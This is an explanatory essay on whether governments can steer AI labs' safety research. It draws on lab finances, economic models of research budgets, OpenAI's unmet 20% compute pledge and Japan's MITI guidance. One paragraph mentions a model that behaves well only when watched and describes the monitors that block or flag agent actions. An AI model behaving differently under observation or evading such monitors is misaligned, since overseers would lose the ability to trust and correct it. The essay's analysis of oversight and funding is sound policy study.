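# Can governments steer AI safety research when private labs do most of the spending?

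## Who pays for AI research and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to find and reduce the serious harm they could do. Much of it happens inside AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also do most of the capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Governments pay for a small part of each. A government that wants more safety research can fund it directly or try to change what the labs study with their own money. Governments have tried for decades to redirect company research in other industries through requests, shared laboratories, prizes, standards and threats of law, with mixed results. How far a government could get with AI through funding alone depends on how its budget compares with the labs' budgets.

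### What the labs spend

For years outsiders had to piece together the labs' finances from leaks. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a US company must publish before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 the company took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Compute is the processing power that AI models need, and Anthropic rents most of it. The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but that figure is no guide to its spending because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge for the rising value of notes the company had issued (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion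 in revenue*, 2026). Its operating loss was $693 million.

Accounts of AI spending often combine several kinds of money. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power supplies that last for years, and much of it comes from the cloud companies that rent capacity to the labs. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026), in the trade magazine R&D World, reports that Goldman Sachs expects capital spending across the AI industry to total about $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031. A lab's own part consists largely of commitments to buy or rent capacity later. Anthropic had made between $542 billion and $567 billion of these commitments, some on contracts of up to 20 years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A week later, the company amended its filing and gave a figure above $895 billion for the coming years, about half of it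 due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Comparing these multi-year sums with a government's research budget for a single year exaggerates the gap many times over.

Running costs are what a lab pays to serve its customers, mainly for inference, the computing that answers their requests. Research spending covers training new models, the experiments that precede it and researchers' pay. The same chips can do both jobs, so a single line for compute in a company's accounts mixes the two. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, used press reports to separate them for Anthropic in 2025. It estimated $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for inference and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, and described the estimates as somewhat speculative. By those estimates, research compute was about 42%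 of Anthropic's expenses. It was 45% at MiniMax and 59% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts because they listed their shares.

A chart in R&D World, linked beside Buntz's article, gives a more direct figure for 2026. It puts Anthropic's research and development expense for the first half of the year at $9.74 billion, more than that of Merck, Eli Lilly or Pfizer. This must overlap with the $8.9 billion for compute, because the two together exceed the total operating costs of about $17 billion implied by revenue plus the operating loss. Much of Anthropic's research spending is on compute, so adding the two figures would count some of it twice.

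OpenAI is larger, though its figures are older. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 shows costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the statement, and the Financial Times verified it. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, its main supplier of compute. Few public budgets could grow as fast as either company. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, and the market research firm Sacra puts its compute spending at $9.86 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone.

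### What governments spend

Public money for AI research is harder to total, because agencies count it differently and a good part of it pays for using AI in other sciences. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a committee of Congress in July 2026 that the US government would spend $5 billion on AI in science. The money is to come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, but Kovac does not say over what period. Kratsios said at the same hearing that overall federal funding for science would fall in 2027. In Britain, the main public research funder, UK Research and Innovation, has about £9 billion (roughly $12 billion) a year for all subjects, of which AI gets a small part.

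On some generous assumptions, the US government spends roughly one dollar on AI research for every four that Anthropic spends. This assumes that Anthropic spends as much on research in the second half of 2026 as it did in the first, for a total of $19.5 billion, and that the whole American pledge is spent in one year and all counts as AI research.

Most changes to the assumptions make the public share smaller. If the pledge covers three years, the ratio is about one to twelve. Even if the whole pledge is counted in a single year, adding half of OpenAI's $34 billion as research spending gives about one to seven. That half is a guess based on the shares Epoch AI found elsewhere, and the total still excludes Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Other corrections would make the public share larger. The pledge may leave out other federal AI research, especially the military's, and Anthropic's expenses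 for the half-year included about $2.3 billion in staff shares and non-cash donations, part of which is probably counted in the research figure. The ratio is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude. Still, the American pledge and the entire budget of UK Research and Innovation add up to about $17 billion, less than one lab's annual research spending at its early 2026 rate.

### What safety research is, and why labs do some of it unprompted

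Alignment researchers try to get a model to do what its developers and users mean. In one common method, people compare the model's answers and the training process rewards the kind they prefer. Interpretability researchers study which patterns inside the model produce a given answer, which might expose a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. Other researchers build ways to supervise AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little human help. Anthropic's own figures indicate the scale of this supervision. One of its systems checks what agents are about to do, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Another reviews finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site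 IT之家 (IT Home).

Labs would do some safety research even without government involvement. A model that ignores instructions or deletes a customer's files is a bad product, and a company can lose clients after a public failure. It can also lose staff. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that employees who had joined for its safety mission might leave if they felt the company was not living up to it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests.

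A lab will probably still do less safety research than society would want. Economists have argued since about 1960, following Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, that firms spend too little on research whose benefits they cannot keep. A safety technique can leak to rivals who paid nothing for it. The harm it prevents may also fall on outsiders. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, even if they have never dealt with the lab. Better safeguards can also cost a lab money directly. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies have reason not to look closely for results that could put off buyers or attract regulators.

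This argument applies much more to some safety research than to the rest. Where a safer model is also more useful, as with following instructions, a lab has a strong reason to pay for the research. The shortfall should be worst for harms that customers never notice, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first looks. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes issues in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial settings. But the figure for universities, which have no such product to protect, was only 6%, so commercial motives are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another reason, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that outside researchers cannot get data on how people use these systems.

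### How much of AI research is about safety

The best-known estimate comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which counted academic papers and found that safety made up 2% of AI research worldwide. The share was 5% among papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1% for China, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). The Georgetown researchers used a broad definition of safety that went beyond catastrophic risk, so a narrower one would have given a lower figure. The count is now mainly of historical interest because most of the papers predate ChatGPT.

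Strauss and colleagues later gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability. The companies published 383 safety papers and 2,157 others, so safety made up 15% of their papers. (The study labels the 2,157 as all generative AI papers, but its total is correct only if the two groups do not overlap.) The universities' share was about 12%. The difference between Georgetown's 2% and the companies' 15% is not evidence of growth, because Georgetown divided by all AI papers, including work on subjects like image recognition, whereas Strauss and colleagues divided by generative AI papers alone and counted reliability as well as safety.

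Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. A paper that took one person a month counts as much as one that took a team a year. Most capability research at a lab also goes into products and never becomes a paper, so paper counts probably make safety look like a larger share of the work than it is.

The figure is much lower when measured by compute. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of the total effort could be larger than 6%. The estimate also covers only one week at one lab, which advertises its concern for safety. A count of safety staff would help,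 but Nolan's figure of 5,300 employees at Anthropic includes everyone from researchers to salespeople.

No AI lab publishes an audited figure for its safety research. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor such numbers. Lifland (2026) calls for all frontier companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports (*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

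An auditor would first need a rule for separating safety research from capability research. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure could classify the work whichever way suited it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would count doubtful cases as capability research because they think missing capability work does more damage than overcounting it. Under such a rule, Anthropic's 6% might well shrink.

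All of these figures are far below what some prominent scientists have asked for. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. *Science* published a revised version, "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", in May 2024. Their target is a share of budgets rather than compute, but even if safety's share of Anthropic's research budget were twice its share of the company's compute, it would be only 12%. A third of the budget, at Anthropic's rate of spending in early 2026, would be about $6.5 billion a year, which is more than the American pledge for AI in science. Public funds for safety research, such as the UK's Alignment Project, are far smaller still, so the labs will have to pay for most of their safety research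 if it is to reach a third of their research budgets.

### An earlier case of small public budgets

Governments have been in a similar position before. The US federal government paid for about half of the country's research and development in the mid-1970s and a little under half ten years later. The Japanese government paid for somewhat more than a quarter in the mid-1970s and about a fifth by the mid-1980s, and companies paid for most of the rest. Defence accounts for much of the difference, since the American military took a large part of the federal money while Japan spent very little on military research. Yet Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry became famous in those years for guiding what private firms developed, even though the education ministry and the Science and Technology Agency both had larger research budgets.

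## What it means to steer research without paying for it

A government steers research when it changes what companies choose to study with their own money. Even a ministry with a modest research budget can have a large effect this way. Meetings with companies don't count as steering if the companies then divide their research budgets as they would have anyway.

Funding differs from steering because the government pays for the work and usually picks the topic. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, treats direct funding, encouraging investment and coordinating research as separate roles for government. A grant steers research only if the recipient also moves some of its own money to the topic.

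Product regulation sets conditions on what a company may sell, and a company can often meet them without doing any research. If a government forbids models that help people make weapons, a lab could withdraw its model from some customers or put a filter in front of it. The rule would steer research only if the lab studied how to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model.

Persuasion alone doesn't change what a company stands to gain or lose. When Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, they controlled nothing that the labs needed. A polite request from an office that also issues licences is more than persuasion, because the company has to consider how the office might respond to a refusal.

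### How a lab divides its research budget

Suppose a lab has a fixed research budget to divide between capability and safety. In each area, the first dollars go to the most promising projects and later dollars to weaker ones. The lab cares about its private return, which is what the lab itself gains through sales, reputation, loyal staff or avoided lawsuits. It moves money to the area where the next dollar earns more, until the last dollar earns the same in both.

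A government can change this split in three ways. It can make safety research more profitable, for instance by buying only models that pass safety tests or by fining companies for accidents. It can make the research cheaper, with a tax credit or free time on a public supercomputer. It can also change what rules a lab expects in the future. If a lab thinks a draft law has a one in four chance of passing, the draft should raise the expected return on safety research by roughly a quarter as much as the law itself would.

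A formula gives some idea of how much a government would have to change a lab's incentives to shift its spending toward safety. Let the lab's private gain be a × ln S + b × ln C, where S and C are the dollars it spends on safety and capability, and a and b measure how much it values each. The last dollar earns a/S in safety and b/C in capability. The lab gains most when these are equal, which makes safety's share of spending a/(a + b). For a lab that spends 5% on safety, b is 19 times a, and the government would have to raise a by about 21% to bring the share to 6%. Even a one-point shift therefore takes a substantial change in incentives, though this result relies on the logarithm, which is only a convenient assumption.

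For the cost channel, the same formula implies that if the government pays a fifth of the cost of every safety project, the lab does 25% more safety research but spends exactly as much of its own money as before. The government therefore provides all the extra money. A lab that responded more strongly to price would spend more of its own money, and one that responded less strongly would spend less.

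*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses fines and subsidies in a market where one company supplies a model and others build products on it. Fines raise safety investment by making accidents more expensive, and subsidies raise it by making safety training cheaper. Fines do not require the government to pay for any research, but they cut profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement of safety rules and covers only everyday failures such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, not catastrophic risk.

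Labs also use their computing power to serve customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers a lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and asks which of the other two uses should shrink when a regulator wants more for safety. If the compute comes from the customers' share, capability research continues at the same pace, so a rise in safety's share doesn't prove that capability research has slowed. Gan's regulator can set the shares directly, which a government trying to steer research cannot do.

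Rivalry also matters, because part of the return to capability research comes from getting there before a competitor. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cites earlier work in which splitting an industry among more rivals shifts its resources from safety towards speed. A lab has less to lose by complying if it expects its competitors to face the same pressure. A measure that covers every lab should therefore change each lab's behavior more than a private request to that lab alone.

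### Evidence that incentives change the direction of research

Economists call the general idea directed technical change. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) models scientists who choose between two technologies, dividing between them until both are equally profitable to work on. Prices, market size and regulation all shift the balance. Fashion can too, if researchers wrongly believe that only one path is feasible. Scientists in the model ignore harm to outsiders, so too many of them work on the more harmful technology.

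The closest example of pure steering in Acemoglu's review of the evidence comes from Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study of vaccines. In 1986 the US government protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began to cover the full cost of flu vaccination. None of these measures paid for research, yet Finkelstein estimated that they made clinical trials of these vaccines 2.5 times as likely. She did not find a matching rise in patents, perhaps because companies already had the knowledge they needed. The government sped up the testing of products that were within reach, which is easier than getting companies to discover something new.

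Energy research also responds to incentives. Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied patents from 80 countries and found that carmakers developed more clean technology and less dirty technology when taxes raised the price of fuel. The effect can fade when the incentive does. Green patenting overall surged while natural gas was expensive and declined once the American shale boom made it cheap.

Past research can also lock in a direction, because advances in a field often make further advances in it easier. In Acemoglu's model, if this effect is strong enough, all research ends up in one of the two technologies, and a modest incentive may not redirect it. This could happen with capability research, since better models help to build the next ones.

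All of these examples had a paying customer. Insurers paid for vaccines and drivers paid for efficient cars. Much safety research has no such buyer, so a government would have to create the demand itself or make the lack of safety expensive.

### Additional effort, relabelling and crowding out

Additional effort is research that would not have happened without the government's action. Relabelling means calling existing work by a name the government favours without changing the work. Crowding out is a fall in firms' own spending on a subject because someone else now pays for it. For example, members of SEMATECH, a consortium of American chipmakers, appear to have cut their own research spending after the consortium began. The leverage ratio is the additional private research spending divided by the public money that prompted it.

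Crowding out can happen between companies as well as between a company and the state. In Tsoy's model, the companies that build products on a lab's AI also do some safety training. As long as they do any, a subsidy to the lab doesn't increase total safety training, because these companies cut theirs by as much as the lab adds.

A hypothetical example shows how much these distinctions matter. A lab has $10 billion a year for research and spends 5% of it, or $500 million, on safety. The government has $50 million. It can give the money to the lab as a grant for safety research, or spend it on a measure, such as writing and testing a safety standard, that raises the lab's safety share to 6%.

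| Invented case | Change in the lab's own safety spending | Additional safety research | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, lab keeps up its own spending | none | $50 million | 0 |
| Grant, lab cuts its own spending by $20 million | –$20 million | $30 million | –0.4 |
| One-point shift, all of it real | +$100 million | $100 million | 2 |
| One-point shift, half of it relabelled | +$50 million | $50 million | 1 |

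If the shift is real, steering yields twice as much additional research as the grant. If half of it is relabelled, the government gets $50 million of additional research either way, but with a grant it can also choose the topic. The lab's published share would be 6% whether or not work was relabelled, so that figure alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

The leverage ratio also depends on what the measure costs. If the government could bring about the same shift, half of it relabelled, for $5 million, the ratio would be 10. A standard might also move four labs at once, while a grant can be spent only once. But even when the ratio is high, the lab's shareholders or customers still pay for the research, and the ratio doesn't show whether the research was any good.

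### Hard cases

If a lab moves the engineers who maintain its content filter, which blocks abusive requests, into a new "safety" division, its safety headcount rises but the work stays the same. Such relabelling need not be cynical. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes cases where companies use the word "safety" for publicity, but also notes that work released by safety teams or well-known safety researchers often gets the label by default. The paper recommends reporting how closely the score on any new safety test tracks a model's general capability. If the two rise together, a lab could improve its safety score just by building a more capable model.

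Training from human feedback is harder to classify because it makes models refuse some harmful requests but also makes them far more pleasant to use. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests asking whether work improves safety relative to general capability, and only some of this training meets that standard. For steering, it matters more whether the lab would have paid for the training anyway. Tsoy counts such training among the things that businesses will pay for, so a government should claim little credit for the ordinary amount. It could claim credit for extra training that no customer wanted, such as training against a rare but very dangerous kind of request.

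If a minister asks a lab for a safety study in March and the lab publishes it in June, the request looks effective even if the lab had already planned and budgeted for the study. The study may be excellent, but the government can fairly take credit only for changes it caused, such as a larger study or an earlier start. Identifying those changes requires knowing what the lab would have done otherwise, which outsiders can rarely observe.

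### Does public money draw in private money?

Economists have had the same difficulty with research subsidies. Governments often support industries because they are thriving or because they are struggling, so a simple comparison of public and private spending can overstate or understate the effect of one on the other. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) avoided this problem by studying military research budgets, which change with wars, elections and terrorist attacks rather than with the prospects of any one industry. They predicted how much of each change would reach each industry, then looked at what companies spent from their own funds a year later. Their data covered 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and more than 12,000 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

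A 10% rise in government funding for an industry increased privately funded research in it by 5% to 6%, an estimate Moretti and colleagues kept in the version published in 2025. For individual French firms that received subsidies, a 10% increase in government funding raised private research by only 1.2%, and that estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Earlier studies of public research funding had given mixed results.

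Moretti and colleagues estimate that each extra public dollar led to $6 of private research across the countries, and each extra public euro led to €0.85 in the French firms. The $6 is so large mainly because private research was on average about twelve times as large as public research, so 5% of private research is a lot of money. In American aerospace, where the two were closer in size, $3.0 billion of defence research led to $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar.

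Applying the $6 to AI safety would be a mistake. For the invented lab above, with $500 million of private safety spending and $50 million of public money, an extra $5 million from the government would bring in $25 million to $30 million of private spending at the industry-wide rate but only $6 million at the French firms' rate. The calculated leverage ratio also rises as the public contribution shrinks, which cannot continue indefinitely.

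Not all the reasons for the effect apply to AI safety either. Public money can pay for laboratories and skills that a company then uses for its own projects, and the results of the funded research can help other firms in the industry. It can also help companies that have trouble borrowing, but this hardly applies to labs that sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If the number of specialists is fixed, however, public projects only take them from private ones. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a sudden grant programme could raise their pay more than it raises the amount of research.

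Moretti and colleagues found that productivity rose along with research spending, which would not have happened if companies had merely relabelled other expenses as research to obtain subsidies. No comparable measure exists for AI safety, where success often means that something did not happen.

This is only indirect evidence on steering. It concerns governments that paid for research, and it measures how much companies then spent in the same industry, not whether they switched from one subject to another, as a lab would have to do. It does show that firms' research budgets respond to what governments do, and that public money need not simply replace private money. The vaccine study is closer to the question, because the government changed the incentives and left the companies to pay for the trials.

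### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25.

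*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to his sources, Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, so the allocation depended on office politics as well as on the return on the last dollar spent.

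The promise was also too vague to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. In April 2026 Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that the team had received about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Under the last reading, the company could have provided that little for the first three years and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

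The words "secured to date" also made a large difference, because they fixed the total at its July 2023 level while OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about threefold a year. If its capacity grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 total would have been about 7% of capacity a year later and about 2% after two years. A share of current compute, by contrast, grows with the total. In Gan's scenario, where total compute doubles every six months, the amount provided by a constant 5% share for safety also doubles every six months.

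OpenAI later broadened its promise well beyond research on controlling superintelligent systems. In 2024 members of the US Senate asked the company in a letter whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing went to safety research. On 1 August Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. A company could meet this wider promise partly by counting filters and product testing that it already paid for.

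No government had asked for the 20%, so its failure was not a failure of government steering. But a government that asked labs for a share of compute would face the same questions about what counts as safety, which total to use and when the compute is due, and it would need someone with access to the records to check the answers. A 20% figure can also refer to something other than research. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the compute cost of its riskiest work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That percentage applies to only part of the company's work, and the added compute is used to monitor models rather than for research.

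## Administrative guidance in Japan

Administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*) is a request without legal force that an official body makes to companies that depend on it for other things. From the early 1950s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) relied on such requests to influence how much companies produced, which plants they built and, less often, what they researched.

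A company may legally refuse guidance, unlike a law. Guidance also differs from a contract because a court would not enforce it against either side. In lobbying, companies make requests of the government, whereas in guidance the government makes requests of companies, although many of MITI's requests began with companies that wanted the ministry to make them. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*, see nothing uniquely Japanese in the practice. Regulators in most rich countries prefer to act informally because it is cheaper. MITI was unusual mainly because in most industries it had no formal power to use if a company ignored its guidance.

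### How a request reached a company

MITI set out its long-term aims with the help of advisory councils, which included business leaders and academics. The councils published "visions" of how the economy should develop. *Keynotes of the Japanese Economy and Trade Policy in the 1980s* describes one that the Industrial Structure Council submitted to the minister in March 1980. Companies could learn from a vision which industries the ministry expected to favour, but it did not commit any company to a research budget.

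The detailed requests came from MITI's divisions. Each industrial sector had its own division, and a trade association linked that division to the companies in the sector, as Yoshikawa explains in *Fair Trade Commission vs. MITI* (1983). In 1952, for example, when the price of cotton yarn was falling, MITI recommended that the major spinning mills together produce no more than 150,000 bales a month, and suggested a maximum for each mill. No statute authorised this, so the mills could lawfully have ignored it. But the ministry also announced that it would cut the raw cotton import quota of any mill that did not comply. All the mills reduced their output, and the price soon steadied.

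### The powers behind the requests

MITI could threaten the cotton mills because it controlled foreign exchange. Dollars were scarce in post-war Japan, and a company needed official approval to buy foreign currency for imports. It also needed approval to license foreign technology, which gave officials a more direct influence on research. A company that could not license a foreign process had to develop its own or stay out of the business.

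These powers worked on foreign companies too. In 1960 IBM wanted permission to send its Japanese subsidiary's profits home, and MITI wanted Japanese manufacturers to have IBM's basic computer patents. Both got what they wanted, according to *Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021). IBM also agreed to delay making computers in Japan by two years, which gave its Japanese rivals time to develop competing models.

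Scholars disagree about how much influence MITI had over credit. Johnson's *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982) points out that as late as 1972 Japanese companies owned only about 16% of their capital, compared with 52% in the United States. Large companies borrowed most of the rest from banks that themselves depended on the Bank of Japan, so the government had a say in which companies could expand. Miwa and Ramseyer reply that banks lent at market rates and officials had no cheap private credit to ration. They cite Sanko Steamship, which gave up government loans in the mid-1950s to escape their conditions and then grew faster than any other company in its industry. The Heritage Foundation's *Industrial Policy* adds that private institutions handled nearly 90% of outstanding loans, but that figure does not settle the dispute, because Johnson argues that the government influenced private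 banks.

The ministry could also offer tax relief. By the 1990s, Japan gave research tax credits for more than 130 specified technologies, according to Stern's *Japan* (1997). A tax credit is closer to a subsidy than to guidance, since any company that meets the description can claim it. Stern also describes a less visible arrangement in which ministries had to approve any new non-profit association, often put a retired official in charge, and tried to control what it did. Some of these associations pooled industry's money for research in fields such as telecommunications and optoelectronics.

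Finally, MITI could protect cartels, which are agreements between competitors to limit output or fix prices. Japan's competition law generally banned them, but MITI promoted special laws that exempted small companies, exporters, depressed industries and others. Between 1953 and March 1982, companies formed 19,762 cartels under these special laws and 265 under the exemptions in the competition law. Guidance led to still more cartels, and Yoshikawa notes that in most of those cases the companies wanted exactly what the ministry was requesting.

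### How MITI grouped the computer makers

Most of MITI's best-known requests concerned output or new plants. The clearest case involving research is computers, where foreign machines made up 79% of the value of deliveries in 1961. In 1960, MITI had proposed combining the Japanese makers into a single state-sponsored company. The makers refused to give up control of their production and sales, and the Ministry of Finance did not want to pay for the plan. MITI settled for a jointly owned company that bought computers from the makers and rented them to customers. It also sponsored a joint research project and steered government agencies and national universities towards Japanese machines.

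By 1968 Japanese computers were outselling foreign ones at home, but in 1970 IBM brought out a new line, the System/370. MITI asked for money to develop competing machines. The Ministry of Finance was again unwilling to fund six companies separately, so in April 1971 MITI formally asked them to form three groups. By November Fujitsu had joined with Hitachi, NEC with Toshiba, and Mitsubishi Electric with Oki. Each group developed a new series of computers, which appeared from 1974. Japan fully opened its computer market in April 1976, and the surge of foreign machines that some observers had feared did not come.

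The government planned to spend 34.1 billion yen over three years from fiscal 1972, then extended the programme to 1976. Shimamoto writes that each group received about 57 billion yen in that time. That figure is probably the total for all three groups, because five years at the planned rate of about 11.4 billion yen a year comes to 57 billion.

The companies did what MITI asked, but it is hard to say how much of their research they would have done without the request. All six were already trying to compete with IBM. They also knew that the government was going to open the market, and two of their American technology suppliers, General Electric and RCA, left the computer business in 1970 and 1971. Some of the six would probably have looked for partners anyway. The request, which came with a subsidy, affected their choice of partners more than their choice of research. MITI had wanted mergers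 in 1960, but none of the groups became a single company.

### Sumitomo Metals and the coal quota

Refusals show better than compliance whether a threat was real. The most famous refusal came from Sumitomo Metals in 1965. Demand for steel had fallen, and in July the heads of the six largest producers agreed to hold output to 90% of its level from the previous October to March. They asked MITI to endorse the limits, hoping this would bind them all and protect them from prosecution. Sumitomo had invested heavily in new equipment and exported more than its rivals, so it wanted the limits to exclude exports. In November it announced it would stop cooperating. Sahashi Shigeru, the ministry's top official, threatened to restrict Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which steelmakers need for their furnaces, and the company threatened to sue.

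Most accounts say that Sumitomo gave in. The legal scholar Frank Upham wrote in 1987 that its president had to visit the other steelmakers and promise to cooperate, and Yoshikawa also says that the threat forced the company to yield. Miwa and Ramseyer concluded from newspapers of the time that Sumitomo won. The company had two months' supply of coal in reserve and planned to produce about 10% more than its quota. MITI supplied only enough coal for the quota, but the reserve would have covered the extra production for about twenty months. MITI therefore never carried out a threat that could have hurt the company.

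The settlement in January 1966 also favoured Sumitomo. The company had exceeded its last quota by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry ignored the exports and deducted only the remaining 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next quota. In August 1966 Sumitomo said it would not observe any limits from October, and MITI ended them within days.

Miwa and Ramseyer write as polemicists, but their account gives dates and tonnages that the usual version lacks. They still describe a compromise, in which Sumitomo accepted the deduction and stayed within the domestic limits for several more months. The threat was weak because the company could hold out for so long, and perhaps also because it was willing to go to court. The other five producers wanted the limits, so the dispute doesn't show that MITI could impose its own plan on an unwilling industry.

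Miwa and Ramseyer go too far, however, when they say that to their knowledge MITI had never before even threatened to use its import powers in this way. The warning to the cotton mills in 1952 appears to have been such a threat. Their argument is stronger for oil. In 1966 the refiner Idemitsu refused to follow its industry's production limits, and the other refiners asked MITI to make it comply. The ministry pleaded and negotiated but did not threaten, and by September it had abandoned the limits.

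### Honda and the bill that failed

Noboru Hatakeyama, a former MITI official, said in an interview with the Japan Economic Foundation that when an industry was unwilling to meet a public need, the ministry would use guidance or try to have a law enacted. In the early 1960s it tried both with car makers. Officials thought Japan had too many car makers to survive foreign competition, and in 1961 they proposed sorting the companies into three groups according to the kind of car they made. At the time, Honda made motorcycles and had never sold a car.

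In 1963 the cabinet sent parliament a bill to give the ministry more power to concentrate selected industries, including cars, special steels and petrochemicals. Sahashi was the bill's main champion. Banks and business groups feared official control, few members of parliament defended the bill, and it lapsed in 1964. Honda started selling a small truck and a sports car in 1963. By its own account, it hurried them to market so that it would already be a car maker if the bill passed.

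MITI wanted the bill because it had no legal power to forbid Honda to make cars, although people often say that Honda's founder defied a ban. Honda also designed its own engines, so it had little need for foreign technology licences. The prospect of a law changed what Honda developed, but in the opposite direction to the one officials wanted.

MITI's rules for petrochemicals backfired in a similar way, even though the ministry did have the power to approve plants in that industry. It wanted a few large producers of ethylene, the raw material for many plastics, and tried to keep newcomers out by raising the minimum size of a new plant from 100,000 tons a year in 1965 to 300,000 in 1967. Companies responded by planning bigger plants. Tonen got around the rules by building small facilities for the stages that MITI regulated and large ones for the later stages, then asking for permission to correct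 the imbalance. Forecasts of demand were also too optimistic, and the industry had far too much capacity in the 1970s.

### The dispute over whether guidance worked

Johnson is the best-known defender of the view that MITI was influential. He accepts that Japan also benefited from high savings, a skilled workforce and access to foreign markets, but argues that state policy made a decisive difference to investment in strategic industries. He thinks companies sometimes revolted against the ministry, but not routinely. The rarity of revolts is weaker evidence of the ministry's power than it seems, because companies have no reason to revolt against requests that suit them.

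Daniel Okimoto's *Between MITI and the Market* (1989) put more weight on the networks between officials and companies. Trade associations, councils, retired officials in company jobs and years of informal contact allowed the two sides to work out policies both could accept. On this view, MITI's influence came largely from its ability to build agreement, so a list of its legal powers would understate that influence. The view is harder to test, though, because a negotiated policy provides little evidence of which side influenced the other.

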